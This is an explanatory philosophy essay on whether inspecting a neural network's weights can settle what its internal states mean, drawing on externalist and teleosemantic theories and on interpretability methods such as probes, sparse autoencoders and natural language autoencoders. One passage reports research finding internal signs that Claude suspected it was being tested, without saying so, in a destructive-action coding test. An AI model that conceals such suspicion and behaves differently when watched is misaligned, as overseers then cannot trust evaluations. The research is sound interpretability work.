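# Can Inspecting a Model's Weights Settle What Its States Mean if Meaning Depends on History?

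## What interpretability reads, and why history might matter

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training the network. They start from arbitrary values, run examples through the network, measure how far each output is from the one they wanted, and use an algorithm to shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the network receives an input, such as a sentence or a picture, it computes a long series of temporary numbers, its activations, which vary from input to input. The last of these determine the output.

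Successful training shows developers that a network does its job, but very little about how. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the weights as implementing algorithms that the developers did not design and in almost all cases do not understand. Interpretability researchers try to work out those algorithms by examining the network's internals. Some of their results are only about mechanism. For example, they recognised after the fact that one small network did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform. Other results are about meaning, such as reports that a network has a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, suspects that it is being tested, or has a certain goal. These reports make claims about what an internal state is about, which many philosophers think depends partly on the state's history or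 surroundings. If they are right, two networks with identical weights could differ in what their states mean, and even a perfect inspection of the weights would not reveal the difference.

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes an ambitious way to read meaning from an AI system, called thought logging. A thought logger would use the computational facts about a system to produce a running record of what it believes and wants. His short example for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Chalmers wants the log to include whole propositions and the system's attitude to each, because a list of active concepts would be of little use for safety. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents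 *kill humans* and in one that represents *don't kill humans*. Attitudes matter because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal. On his account, active judgements would show up in the activations, while standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be stored in the weights.

He says a logger may draw on facts about structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history, plus facts about the environment where they are relevant. He doesn't single out history for comment there, and most of the working methods leave it out.

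### How researchers get from numbers to a claim about meaning

Kenneth Li and colleagues, in a 2023 experiment that Chalmers discusses, tested whether a network that plays the board game Othello keeps track of the board or only produces plausible moves. They trained probes on the network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a black piece stands on e4, for example. The probes worked, so the activations carried information about the board.

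That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a large network will contain many correlations that it never uses. So the experimenters also changed the activations from the pattern for a black piece on e4 to the pattern for a white one, and the network's next moves suited a white piece. This is much better evidence that the network represents the colour of the piece on e4, since it shows that the pattern affects what the network does.

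Probes are limited because the researcher must think of the question in advance and know the right answers to train the probe. This is easy in Othello but nearly impossible for a chatbot's goals, because nobody has a set of activations labelled with the goals behind them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. It learns the dictionary itself, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. They then look at what activates each entry. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using a dictionary of 34 million entries, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. According to Chalmers, just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, and Claude did much of the interpreting. One entry responded to mentions and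 pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

Sharkey and colleagues list many problems with sparse autoencoders. When researchers made GPT-4 run on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend on the text used to build the dictionary. Dictionaries built from chat transcripts have a good entry for refusing harmful requests, which those built from general text tend to lack. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as valuable.

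Newer methods give their results in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer ordinary questions about them. In one demonstration, the inspected model must get the user to guess the word "tree" without using it, and the oracle reveals both the word and the aim of the game. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Such an answer would be correct but show nothing about how the model interpreted the text.

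*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the nearest thing so far to a thought log. The researchers train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a paragraph of English, and a second copy to turn the paragraph back into the activation. A description scores well if the second copy can rebuild the original activation from it. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through a rhyming couplet, it produced a description of the model already planning "rabbit" as the closing rhyme. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into an activation, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time.

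Some of the descriptions look like reports of belief. In a coding test that gave Claude the chance to do something destructive, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use by consenting customers. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions tracked a real suspicion. But they sometimes include made-up details that were never in the transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth to check the suspicion against, since they regard the model's underlying beliefs as unobservable.

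All these methods rely on one of two rough ideas about what gives a state its meaning, both of which Chalmers finds throughout the philosophical literature. Probes fit the idea that a state represents what it carries information about, and interventions fit the idea that it represents whatever it steers later processing and behaviour towards. The first idea is incomplete, because a state carries information about cats if it correlates with cats *under the relevant conditions*, and somebody has to decide which conditions those are. A probe measures the correlation over whatever inputs the researcher has gathered. Chalmers allows that the relevant conditions may instead be those of evolution or training, in which case the relevant correlation is a past one.

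### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers look for "features", a word they use in two ways. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. Sometimes a feature is a part of the network, connected to other features by weights. Sometimes it is something in a picture that the network detects, such as a dog's head or the colour red. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the standard philosophical distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, for instance a direction in the space of possible activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a bridge, a dog's head, or the fact that the piece on e4 is black.

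Inspection is good at finding vehicles, the internal states that carry content. Two networks with identical weights have the same vehicles and respond to any input with the same activations. It is much less clear what settles the content. The Golden Gate entry in Claude's dictionary sometimes responds to other bridges. It could represent the Golden Gate Bridge and occasionally misfire, or it could represent bridges that look a certain way and never misfire. A longer list of the pictures that activate it won't decide between these descriptions, because both fit the same list and differ only in which items count as mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, the problem is to explain what makes that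 state about dogs rather than about dogs-or-badly-lit-horses.

Narrow content is content that a system's internal state fixes by itself, so internal duplicates must share it. Wide content can differ between internal duplicates. Philosophers call the thesis that at least some content is wide externalism, and people who accept it have mostly been persuaded by two stories.

The first is from Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but something with a complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ. At normal temperatures, nobody could tell the two liquids apart. In 1750, before either planet has the chemistry to find out, an Earthling called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth both use the word "water". Putnam supposes that they have the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue.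 Yet Oscar's word applies to H2O and his double's to XYZ. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because the speaker's inner state alone doesn't determine what a word applies to.

The second story comes from Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to carry on writing his papers. Davidson denies that it recognises anyone, since it has never met anyone, or that it means anything by "house", since it never learned the word. He adds in a footnote that an artificial or accidental creature could come to think, given time to build up a causal history with the things around it.

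The stories separate a speaker's surroundings from the speaker's past, which usually go together. Oscar and his double differ both in where they live and in where they learned to speak. Davidson thinks the learning is what matters, and he reads Putnam that way too. Swampman has the surroundings but no past. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, mentions a third case, in which Putnam himself is secretly moved to Twin Earth. His past connects his word "water" to one liquid, while everything he now drinks connects it to another. Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a past, so the useful question about networks is usually which past they have, not whether they have one.

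### The argument

Put together, these ideas yield a short argument against reading meaning from weights alone.

1. What a network's internal states represent depends partly on the network's history.
2. Two networks can have identical weights and yet have histories that differ in the respects that matter for premise 1.
3. So the weights alone do not fix what the states represent.

Adding the activations would not help, since identical weights give identical activations on identical inputs.

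Millikan defends a very strong version of Premise 1, the philosophical premise, in which only history determines what a thought refers to. A milder version has wide support. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes near-agreement among philosophers of cognitive science that content comes from natural relations between inner states and external things, and counts histories of selection and learning among the relations that matter. The best-developed theories of this sort, known as teleosemantics, tie a state's content to its function, usually the job that past selection or learning gave it.

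Arithmetic on a simple classifier can prove premise 2. The classifier receives two inputs, whether a picture contains fur and whether it contains snow, each coded as 1 or 0. Its only adjustable numbers are one weight for each input. It adds the weights of the features present to get a sum, z, and outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 counts as "yes".

Both weights start at 0. Every positive picture in the training set contains both fur and snow, and every negative picture contains neither. The standard training rule for this kind of classifier, called a logistic classifier, subtracts the score from the correct label (1 or 0), multiplies the difference by a step size called the learning rate, and adds the result to the weight of each feature present. For one positive picture, the sum is 0, so the score is 0.5 and the difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both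 features are present, so with a learning rate of 1, both weights rise to 0.5. Negative pictures don't change the weights because they contain neither feature.

Suppose the person who labelled the pictures was marking wolves, and every wolf happened to be standing in snow. Or suppose the person was marking snow, and every snowy picture happened to include a wolf. The pictures, labels and final weights are the same in both cases. More training wouldn't separate them. A second positive picture takes both weights to about 0.77, and they stay equal however long training continues.

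The two histories do disagree about which answers are mistakes. Here are the scores after the first step, treating fur as the mark of a wolf:

| Picture | Score | If the labeller was marking wolves | If the labeller was marking snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and snow | 0.73 | "Yes" is right | "Yes" is right |
| Fur alone | 0.62 | "Yes" is right | "Yes" is wrong |
| Snow alone | 0.62 | "Yes" is wrong | "Yes" is right |

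One could object that the labeller's intention isn't part of the classifier's history, since the training files in the two cases are identical. A different training set avoids this objection. The classifier starts again from (0, 0) and is shown a positive picture with fur alone, which raises the fur weight to 0.5. It is then shown a positive picture with snow alone. The snow weight is still 0, so the score is again 0.5, and the snow weight also rises to 0.5. The classifier has reached (0.5, 0.5) in two steps, from different pictures, under a labeller who evidently accepted either feature without the other. Someone given only the finished weights could not tell which of the three histories produced them.

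None of this makes premise 1 more or less plausible. A critic can accept every number and reply that the classifier responds equally to fur and to snow, that this is all the content it has, and that the labeller's intentions are irrelevant. It's also doubtful that anything with two weights represents wolves in a sense worth arguing about. Nor does the example show that two realistic training runs on different data would ever produce the same billions of weights, which is a question about forging, the search for other training data that would produce a given set of weights. But the version with two labellers applies to networks of any size, because someone could always have assembled the same data for a different purpose.

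### Three things "settle" can mean

Whether weights can settle what a network's states mean sounds like one question, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

The argument above is about constitution, or whether the past is part of what makes a state mean what it does, as Davidson thinks having learned the word is part of what makes "house" mean house. If so, the labeller's task partly determines that one classifier represents wolves and the other snow, and a thought logger that reads only the weights lacks an input it needs.

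History can also be evidence of what a state means, whether or not it helps determine that meaning. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English and paired with replies left in the original language. The discovery supported their reading and helped explain the behaviour. It would have been equally useful if meaning depended only on the model's present internal state, just as a patient's medical history can help a doctor diagnose a disease that consists entirely in the present state of the lungs.

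Two networks with identical weights treat the same input in the same way, apart from any deliberate randomness in how they pick their words. Once the weights and the input are known, history therefore adds nothing to a prediction of the output. Both wolf-and-snow classifiers give an empty snowfield 0.62, whatever the labeller had in mind. This is a serious reason to suspect that a historical difference in content could be real and still not matter to people working on AI safety. The argument's force depends on someone being able to work out from the weights what a network will do, which is easy for two weights but beyond any current method for a large language model. The argument also covers only prediction. A developer looking at the snowfield wants to know whether 0.62 is a fault to be corrected, and the calculation that produces the number does not settle that. The developer may not need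 the classifier's past to settle it either, if what matters is what the developer wants from the classifier now.

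## The case that weights alone cannot fix content

The case for history begins with the difficulty of finding, inside a system, a standard by which its states could count as wrong. Fodor's disjunction problem illustrates this. Suppose a state means whatever triggers it. If a horse in fog triggers a network's dog-detector, then the detector means "dog or horse in fog", and the network has made no mistake. Any other trigger would become part of the meaning in the same way, so the state could never be wrong. It's doubtful that such a state represents anything, because representing the world as being a certain way involves the possibility of being wrong about it.

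A state's content can't be defined as its most frequent trigger. *The Vector Grounding Problem* mentions prey animals, for which a false alarm does far less harm than a missed predator, so an animal may often be wrong about predators and still represent them. Defining content as whatever triggers the state in good conditions isn't enough either, because one must then explain why daylight is good and fog is bad without assuming that the state is about dogs. Landau and Keren describe a further problem that arises even without errors. The dog causes the state through a chain that includes the light the dog reflects and the image this light forms. The state correlates with every link in the chain, so correlation doesn't single out the dog.

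Fodor had his own answer, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates with zebras. A mule painted to look like a zebra can set off someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras set it off. The link to mules depends on the link to zebras and not the other way round, so the concept is about zebras. This answer does not appeal to the past, but other philosophers looked for the missing standard in how the state came about.

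### How the past marks some triggers as errors

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring, so pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that thumps without pumping has failed. Teleosemantics, an approach associated especially with Ruth Millikan, treats representation in the same way. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) repeats its best-known example, a frog that shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. The function of the frog's eyes, brain and tongue is to catch flies, because that is what they did for its ancestors, so the frog has misrepresented the dirt as a fly. Its nervous system may have done exactly what it does when there is a fly, but the response still counts as an error because of this evolutionary history.

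Fred Dretske based a similar standard on an individual's learning history. On his account, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, a state represents whatever it carried information about when the learner finished acquiring it. A state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the state and certain background conditions, a dog is certain to be there. If the dog-detector met this requirement when its training ended, its content is "dog", and it is in error when it later responds to a horse in the fog. The account depends heavily on when learning stops, which makes it awkward to apply to a network that its developers keep updating.

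Landau and Keren stress that, on teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends partly on which parts of the system use it and what they use it for. An interpretability researcher can look for those uses in the weights by tracing how later layers respond to the state. But nothing in the weights marks some uses as successes and others as failures, so teleosemanticists appeal to past selection or learning to make that distinction.

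### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea's version, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), carries over most easily to machines because evolution is only one of the histories he accepts. Shea uses the term "task functions" for the outcomes that a system is supposed to produce. The philosopher Iwan Williams sets out Shea's account and applies it to chatbots in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025).

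1. Find something that the system is robustly disposed to do. Frogs snap at little black things that fly past.
2. Find the process that made the disposition last. Shea allows three kinds: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a behaviour's contribution to keeping an individual system going. Getting food can do all three jobs, since it helps a frog to breed, rewards what the frog just did, and keeps the frog alive to do it again.
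3. Ask which past outcomes drove that process. An outcome counts as a success today if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition. Anything else the behaviour brings about is an accident or a failure.
4. Ask which properties of those outcomes did the causal work. The things that frogs caught were both black and nutritious, but only their being nutritious explains why the habit lasted. A frog that catches a black pellet has therefore failed.
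5. Look for the internal states that explain the successes, and for the relation to the outside world that makes them useful. That relation gives the states their content.

The fifth step needs some care, because it is easy to find relations between the inside of a system and the outside. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to line up with something in the environment, but the shades represent nothing because nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, they don't represent the asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog eats.

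A better case is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells each respond to a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so their connections form a rough map. According to several models of how rats plan a route, the brain finds the shortest way to a goal by running this network without moving the body. If those models are right, the match between the cells and the places helps explain why the rat reaches its goal, and the cells represent the places.

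On this account, the two classifiers in the wolf-and-snow example also have different tasks, because wolves drove the learning in one history and snow drove it in the other. Philosophers disagree, even about amphibians, over whether selection can separate properties that always occur together. Karen Neander holds that a toad's state represents small, dark, moving things, not flies or food.

Shea doesn't require a long history for a state to have content. Landau and Keren report that he denies settled content to a newly formed Swampman but thinks it can acquire some by learning from feedback. They also count design among the sources of function he accepts. A trained network has been extensively designed and has learned from a great deal of feedback.

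### Warsaw after the capital moves

Williams builds his main example on an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues. They gave a language model the example of France and Paris, then asked about Poland. In certain layers, the model added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its activations, which shifted the output they favoured from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to shift the favoured output from China to Beijing and from Somalia to Mogadishu. Often the vector only moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The experiment is still good evidence of how these models get from a country to its capital.

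The experiment leaves open what the model's task is. It could be to name the capital of Poland or to predict the word most likely to come next. Normally the same answer is correct for both tasks. Williams separates them by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, that nobody retrains the model, and that the news spreads slowly, so most people still complete the sentence with "Warsaw". The model also still outputs "Warsaw", which is now wrong if its task is to name the capital but still right if its task is to predict the likely next word. Its weights and the activations that the question produces haven't changed.

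To decide between the descriptions, Williams looks at how the model acquired its dispositions. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge body of text. Given part of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm compares this prediction with the token that follows. The comparison doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. If people usually write something false, the algorithm will train the model to assign the falsehood a high probability. So pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce likely text.

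Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers on criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so an answer can now lose because it is false. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Williams concludes that a model trained this way has the task of giving appropriate and truthful answers. Answering "Warsaw" after the move to Kraków is a mistake for such a model, but not for one that has only been pretrained.

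The conclusion about feedback is slightly too simple, because raters can reward only what they believe. A rater who had missed the news would also approve of "Warsaw". So feedback arguably selects for answers that raters think are true. This difference hardly matters for well-known capitals, where raters' beliefs follow the facts, but it matters a good deal on subjects where raters are often wrong.

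Knowing a model's standard of success isn't enough to tell what its internal states represent. A pretrained model might store real facts about capitals and use them to predict text. To continue a passage by someone bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it might rely entirely on which words tend to appear together. Williams proposes testing this by shifting the model's internal geometry closer to the actual relations between countries and capitals, then closer to the pattern of words in text, and seeing which change improves performance more. The two patterns differ, since "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

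In this experiment, a model's history affects how researchers should score the results. If a model has only been pretrained, an improvement means likelier text, whereas for a model trained on feedback it means truer answers. Williams criticises a study by Chen and colleagues (2023) on this point. They found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. Pushing the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. But the researchers scored the answers against the facts, although both models had only been pretrained. They also didn't test the rival explanation that the models were using patterns among words. The second problem seems more serious, because for most cities the true country is also the likely next word, so either scoring method would probably give much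 the same result.

### Does pretraining select only for predicting text?

Grindrod argues that pretraining connects a language model's states only to words. This would be a problem for the historical view, because most of a model's training is pretraining. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would plausibly learn to predict the next token well and to write new text that resembled its training text. He concludes that success at prediction doesn't give a model a function that involves the world.

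Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model that has to predict the words of a physics textbook will do better with some internal grasp of physics. They treat training as a form of selection, in which an arrangement of weights persists because it reduces prediction error, and that reduction gives the arrangement its function. Biological mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm pushes weights towards lower error, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason to think this difference matters, since evolution and training both set a standard of better and worse. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, adds that models have too little room to memorise their training text, so they have to guess, and a model of the world helps them do so.

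This reply is persuasive. Natural selection selects only for leaving descendants, and nobody infers that frogs can represent only descendants. Grindrod's artificial language is a special case because it doesn't describe a world that a model could learn about. Human text is different, since the physical world strongly influenced what people wrote about physics. His example shows that learning to predict text need not produce states that are about the world, but not that it never does. Experiments like Williams's are needed to establish whether a particular state in a particular model came to track geography or only which words occur together.

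Coelho Mollo and Millière take a middle position in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. The feedback stage supplies an ultimate function that involves the world, because truthfulness is one of its criteria. Without feedback, they expect such functions only in special cases. For example, a prompt that pairs colour names with their numerical codes can set a standard of correctness for the answer that follows. Games are another case, since a network trained only to predict Othello moves may acquire the function of predicting *legal* moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to reduce its errors.

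Their account unexpectedly implies that a chatbot trained only on text and feedback may be better connected to the world than a model that has processed millions of photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gets no feedback about truth and has no obvious source of a function that involves the world. Similarly, the robot SayCan uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never alter that model. On this view, the robot's body therefore contributes nothing to the content of the model's states.

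Othello doesn't seem to be a special case. If a network can acquire the function of tracking the rules of a game because this helps it predict moves, another network could acquire the function of tracking where cities are because this helps it predict sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein's more generous view of pretraining looks more consistent, although it leaves open which states have such functions.

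Grindrod also doubts that feedback could be what gives a model's words meaning. Feedback is a relatively small adjustment at the end of training, and GPT-3 outperformed earlier, specially tuned models on a range of language tasks before any adjustment of its own. He prefers to explain the meaning of a model's words by the language they belong to, which existed before the model did. This is a good objection to the view that states mean nothing until feedback begins. It has less force against Williams, who holds that feedback changes what counts as a mistake. A brief adjustment can do that, just as a small rule change can make a legal move a foul.

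### How a credit score comes to mean "high risk"

Another argument for the same conclusion concerns names rather than functions. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke considers a speaker who has picked up the name "Feynman" and knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. That description fits many people, yet the speaker still refers to Feynman. Kripke explains this by a chain of use. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and each new user intends to refer to the same person as the last. The speaker refers to Feynman because of these past events, and nothing in the speaker's head would be enough to pick him out.

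Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt this idea to a fictional neural network called SmartCredit. It gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank turns her down as high risk. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. For some programs, reading the code would answer a question like hers. A short program can test whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor, and a prime is just a whole number above 1 with no divisors other than 1 and itself. The bank can show Lucie every calculation in SmartCredit's ten layers, and she will find nothing comparable. Cappelen and Dever think she is looking in the wrong place, and compare her to someone who examines a banknote's threads under a microscope to find out why it is valuable.

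Kripke's account has to be adapted to fit a machine, since SmartCredit never points at anything and doesn't intend to use a word as other people do. In Cappelen and Dever's version, the part of its history that replaces the naming ceremony is its training. Programmers labelled past customers as high or low risk, scored the network on how well it matched the labels, and adjusted its weights accordingly. On their account, the output means "high risk" because this process anchored it to that property.

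Much then depends on the details of the history, as Cappelen and Dever admit. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of old cases and wrongly marks three customers, A, B and C, as high risk. The network's output may mean "high risk, or A, B or C" if it means whatever the customers with that label really had in common, but it means "high risk" if it means what Pat intended by the label. Pat might also invent some customers to enlarge the training set, and there is no fact about whether an invented customer would have repaid a loan. Perhaps the network then learns to detect people whom *Pat would consider* high risk. The disjunction problem therefore recurs within the history that was meant to solve it, and appealing to Pat's intentions solves it only by relying on a person whose thoughts already have content.

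The choice of scoring rule raises a similar problem. Suppose a customer really is high risk, and the network lowers its estimate of that probability from 1% to 0.1%. The Brier score, a common rule, increases the penalty by less than 2%, from 1.960 to 1.996, while the logarithmic score increases it by half, from 2 to 3. Training under the logarithmic score therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if bitcoin speculators are especially hard to judge, one version of their theory might yield the content "high risk", and another "bitcoin speculator, or high risk". They would choose whichever version gives the system's users more knowledge, which depends on how many speculators apply and what the bank does with the scores. So even on their theory, history leaves the content partly open, and present use helps to settle it.

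Cappelen and Dever's account is also better suited to outputs than to the internal states that interpretability researchers study, which they set aside as a harder problem. Nobody labelled examples for the Golden Gate entry in Claude's dictionary the way people labelled the customers. Shea's account has more to offer here, because a state can acquire a function by contributing to successful outputs, even if nobody ever named it.

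### Identical models with different pasts

Søgaard sorts the positions in this debate by the kinds of meaning they allow a language model to have. He separates inferential meaning, which consists of relations between expressions (a car is a vehicle), from reference, which connects words to things. He also asks whether reference comes from causes inside the model, such as its map of some domain, or outside it, such as its training data and the people who produced that data.

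| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference from internal causes | Reference from external causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No | No |
| Internal maps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chains of use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbots only | Yes | No | Only with human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

He puts Cappelen and Dever in the fourth row and Coelho Mollo and Millière in the fifth. The second placement is slightly unfair, because Coelho Mollo and Millière make exceptions for prompts and games.

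Søgaard has several arguments against explaining reference by external causes alone. Two models that start from different random weights might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has connected doors with slamming and the other because it has connected them with Benny. The first seems to understand the sentence better, even though both learned from the same text. Another model might be exposed to as much human language as any other but learn only that capital letters tend to follow full stops. The final weights also depend on the random starting weights, which Søgaard thinks external factors don't fully determine.

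These are good reasons to think history isn't sufficient for content, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, and Søgaard doesn't claim they do. In his own view, colour words get their reference more naturally from internal maps, and proper names from chains of use. Shea's theory requires the right internal workings as well as the right past, so these reasons don't count against it.

One of Søgaard's arguments directly threatens the historical view. Human feedback normally changes a model's weights, so the two models that say "Warsaw" would normally be different networks. Søgaard therefore imagines a pretrained model already so good at conversation that the feedback stage leaves every weight unchanged. Anyone who holds that only chatbots refer to things must say that the model refers after feedback but not before, although its weights are identical. If people then upload both models and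 make copies, and copies of those copies, some will refer and others will not, which Søgaard finds absurd.

A defender of the historical view could say that the feedback did nothing in this case, and so gave the model no new function. Søgaard anticipates this reply and points out that a change to one weight in a billion, at the hundredth decimal place, would then be enough to create reference. It seems better to accept that identical models can differ in meaning, and to show that this is less strange than it sounds. Suppose two identical clocks both read three o'clock, but somebody set one to Lisbon time and the other to Madrid time, which is an hour ahead. At most one is right, and nobody could tell which by examining the clocks. It isn't absurd to judge identical things by different standards, and the Warsaw case requires only that. The obvious objection is that clocks have only the meaning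 we give them, and the same may be true of networks.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that learns to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo and is then emailed to Austin. It would be natural to treat the email as part of the copy's history, so that the copy's outputs are about ducks too. They are less sure about a network that recognises one species of duck until a program rewrites its weights to pick out another, or a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. If the detector starts to disagree with its original labels, it may have become better at finding cancer, discovered a more useful medical category, or begun to produce nonsense. Its present weights fit all three descriptions until someone decides whether its outputs should still be judged by the old labels.

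### What the view asks of interpretability

Cappelen and Dever argue that we don't need to study a network's internal structure to explain what it does, since people have always explained their decisions to one another without knowing anything about neurons. They are tempted to call such study irrelevant as well. The arguments above don't support a conclusion this radical. Merullo's team had to look inside a model to learn how it gets from Poland to Warsaw, and on Shea's account, nobody can say what a state represents without knowing how the rest of the system uses it.

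In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a few pieces of coloured tape on a stop sign can cause an image classifier to miss the sign, though a human driver would hardly notice the tape. Engineers call this a misclassification. Judged by its internal workings alone, however, the classifier responds to some complicated property of the pixels, and it correctly stops responding when the tape removes that property. The engineers can call this an error only because they take the classifier to be a stop-sign detector, and on the historical view it is a stop-sign detector because of how they trained it.

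If the view is right, interpreting a model requires its training record as well as its weights and activations. The builders of a thought logger for a chatbot would need to know which stages of training the model went through, what each stage rewarded, and what instructions the raters had. If a probe gave the same reading before and after training on human feedback, researchers couldn't assume that the reading had the same content both times. Researchers who edit an internal state and test whether performance improves would have to choose a measure of performance that suits the model's training history.

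## The case that the present state is enough

Even if only one of Søgaard's two identical models refers to anything, both will give the same answers to the same questions. Someone whose job is to predict a model's behavior might wonder why the difference matters. Philosophers had much the same argument about human minds in the 1970s and 1980s, and those who wanted to keep history out of psychology made a case that applies to neural networks with little change.

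### Replicas and a dreaming computer

Stephen Stich, in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), imagines a technology that can build an atom-for-atom replica of a person. His principle of autonomy holds that a psychological explanation of behaviour may use only properties that a person shares with every such replica, or more exactly, properties that depend wholly on the person's current, internal, physical state. A difference in history or surroundings that leaves this state unchanged therefore cannot matter to the explanation.

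Stich accepts that a person and a replica differ in ways we ordinarily call psychological. Someone who watched the Watergate hearings remembers them, while a replica built last week only seems to. He treats remembering as a hybrid of seeming to remember and a fact about where that seeming came from, and he thinks only the seeming explains what the person does. In a similar example, Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number because he believes it. He would have written the same answer if the person who told him had only been guessing, although he then wouldn't have *known* it.

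Ordinary beliefs also fail the test. Stich's premise is that if your belief is true and mine is false, we don't have the same belief. He believes that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem. His new replica would sincerely say the same, but it has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false and must be a different one. Since the two are physically identical, the principle excludes this difference in belief from any explanation of why both say they have tasted the wine. Stich makes the same argument about a man who is frozen, shipped to Iceland and thawed a century or two later, still believing that there are strawberry farms nearby. In his version of Twin Earth, an ancestor of his hears that lizards dissolve in water, which is false, and the ancestor's double hears the same sentence on a planet where some lizards do dissolve in XYZ.

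Stich's principle supports the view that historical content does not help explain behaviour, but a further argument is needed to show that the weights settle what the states mean. Stich suspects that whatever the replicas have in common isn't true or false, refers to nothing, and so isn't a belief. If he is right, a perfect inspection of a network would uncover everything that explains its behaviour without uncovering any content.

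Jerry Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which appears in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, starts from the idea that thinking is computation. A computer manipulates symbols according to their form (roughly, their shape), without access to whether they are true or what they refer to. Fodor calls this the formality condition. His example is Terry Winograd's program, which simulated stacking blocks on request and discussed its work in something like English. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, so everything the program "believed" about them was false, but this made no difference to its calculations. Fodor describes it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Methodological solipsism is the policy of studying minds in the same way, without asking what their representations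 are connected to outside.

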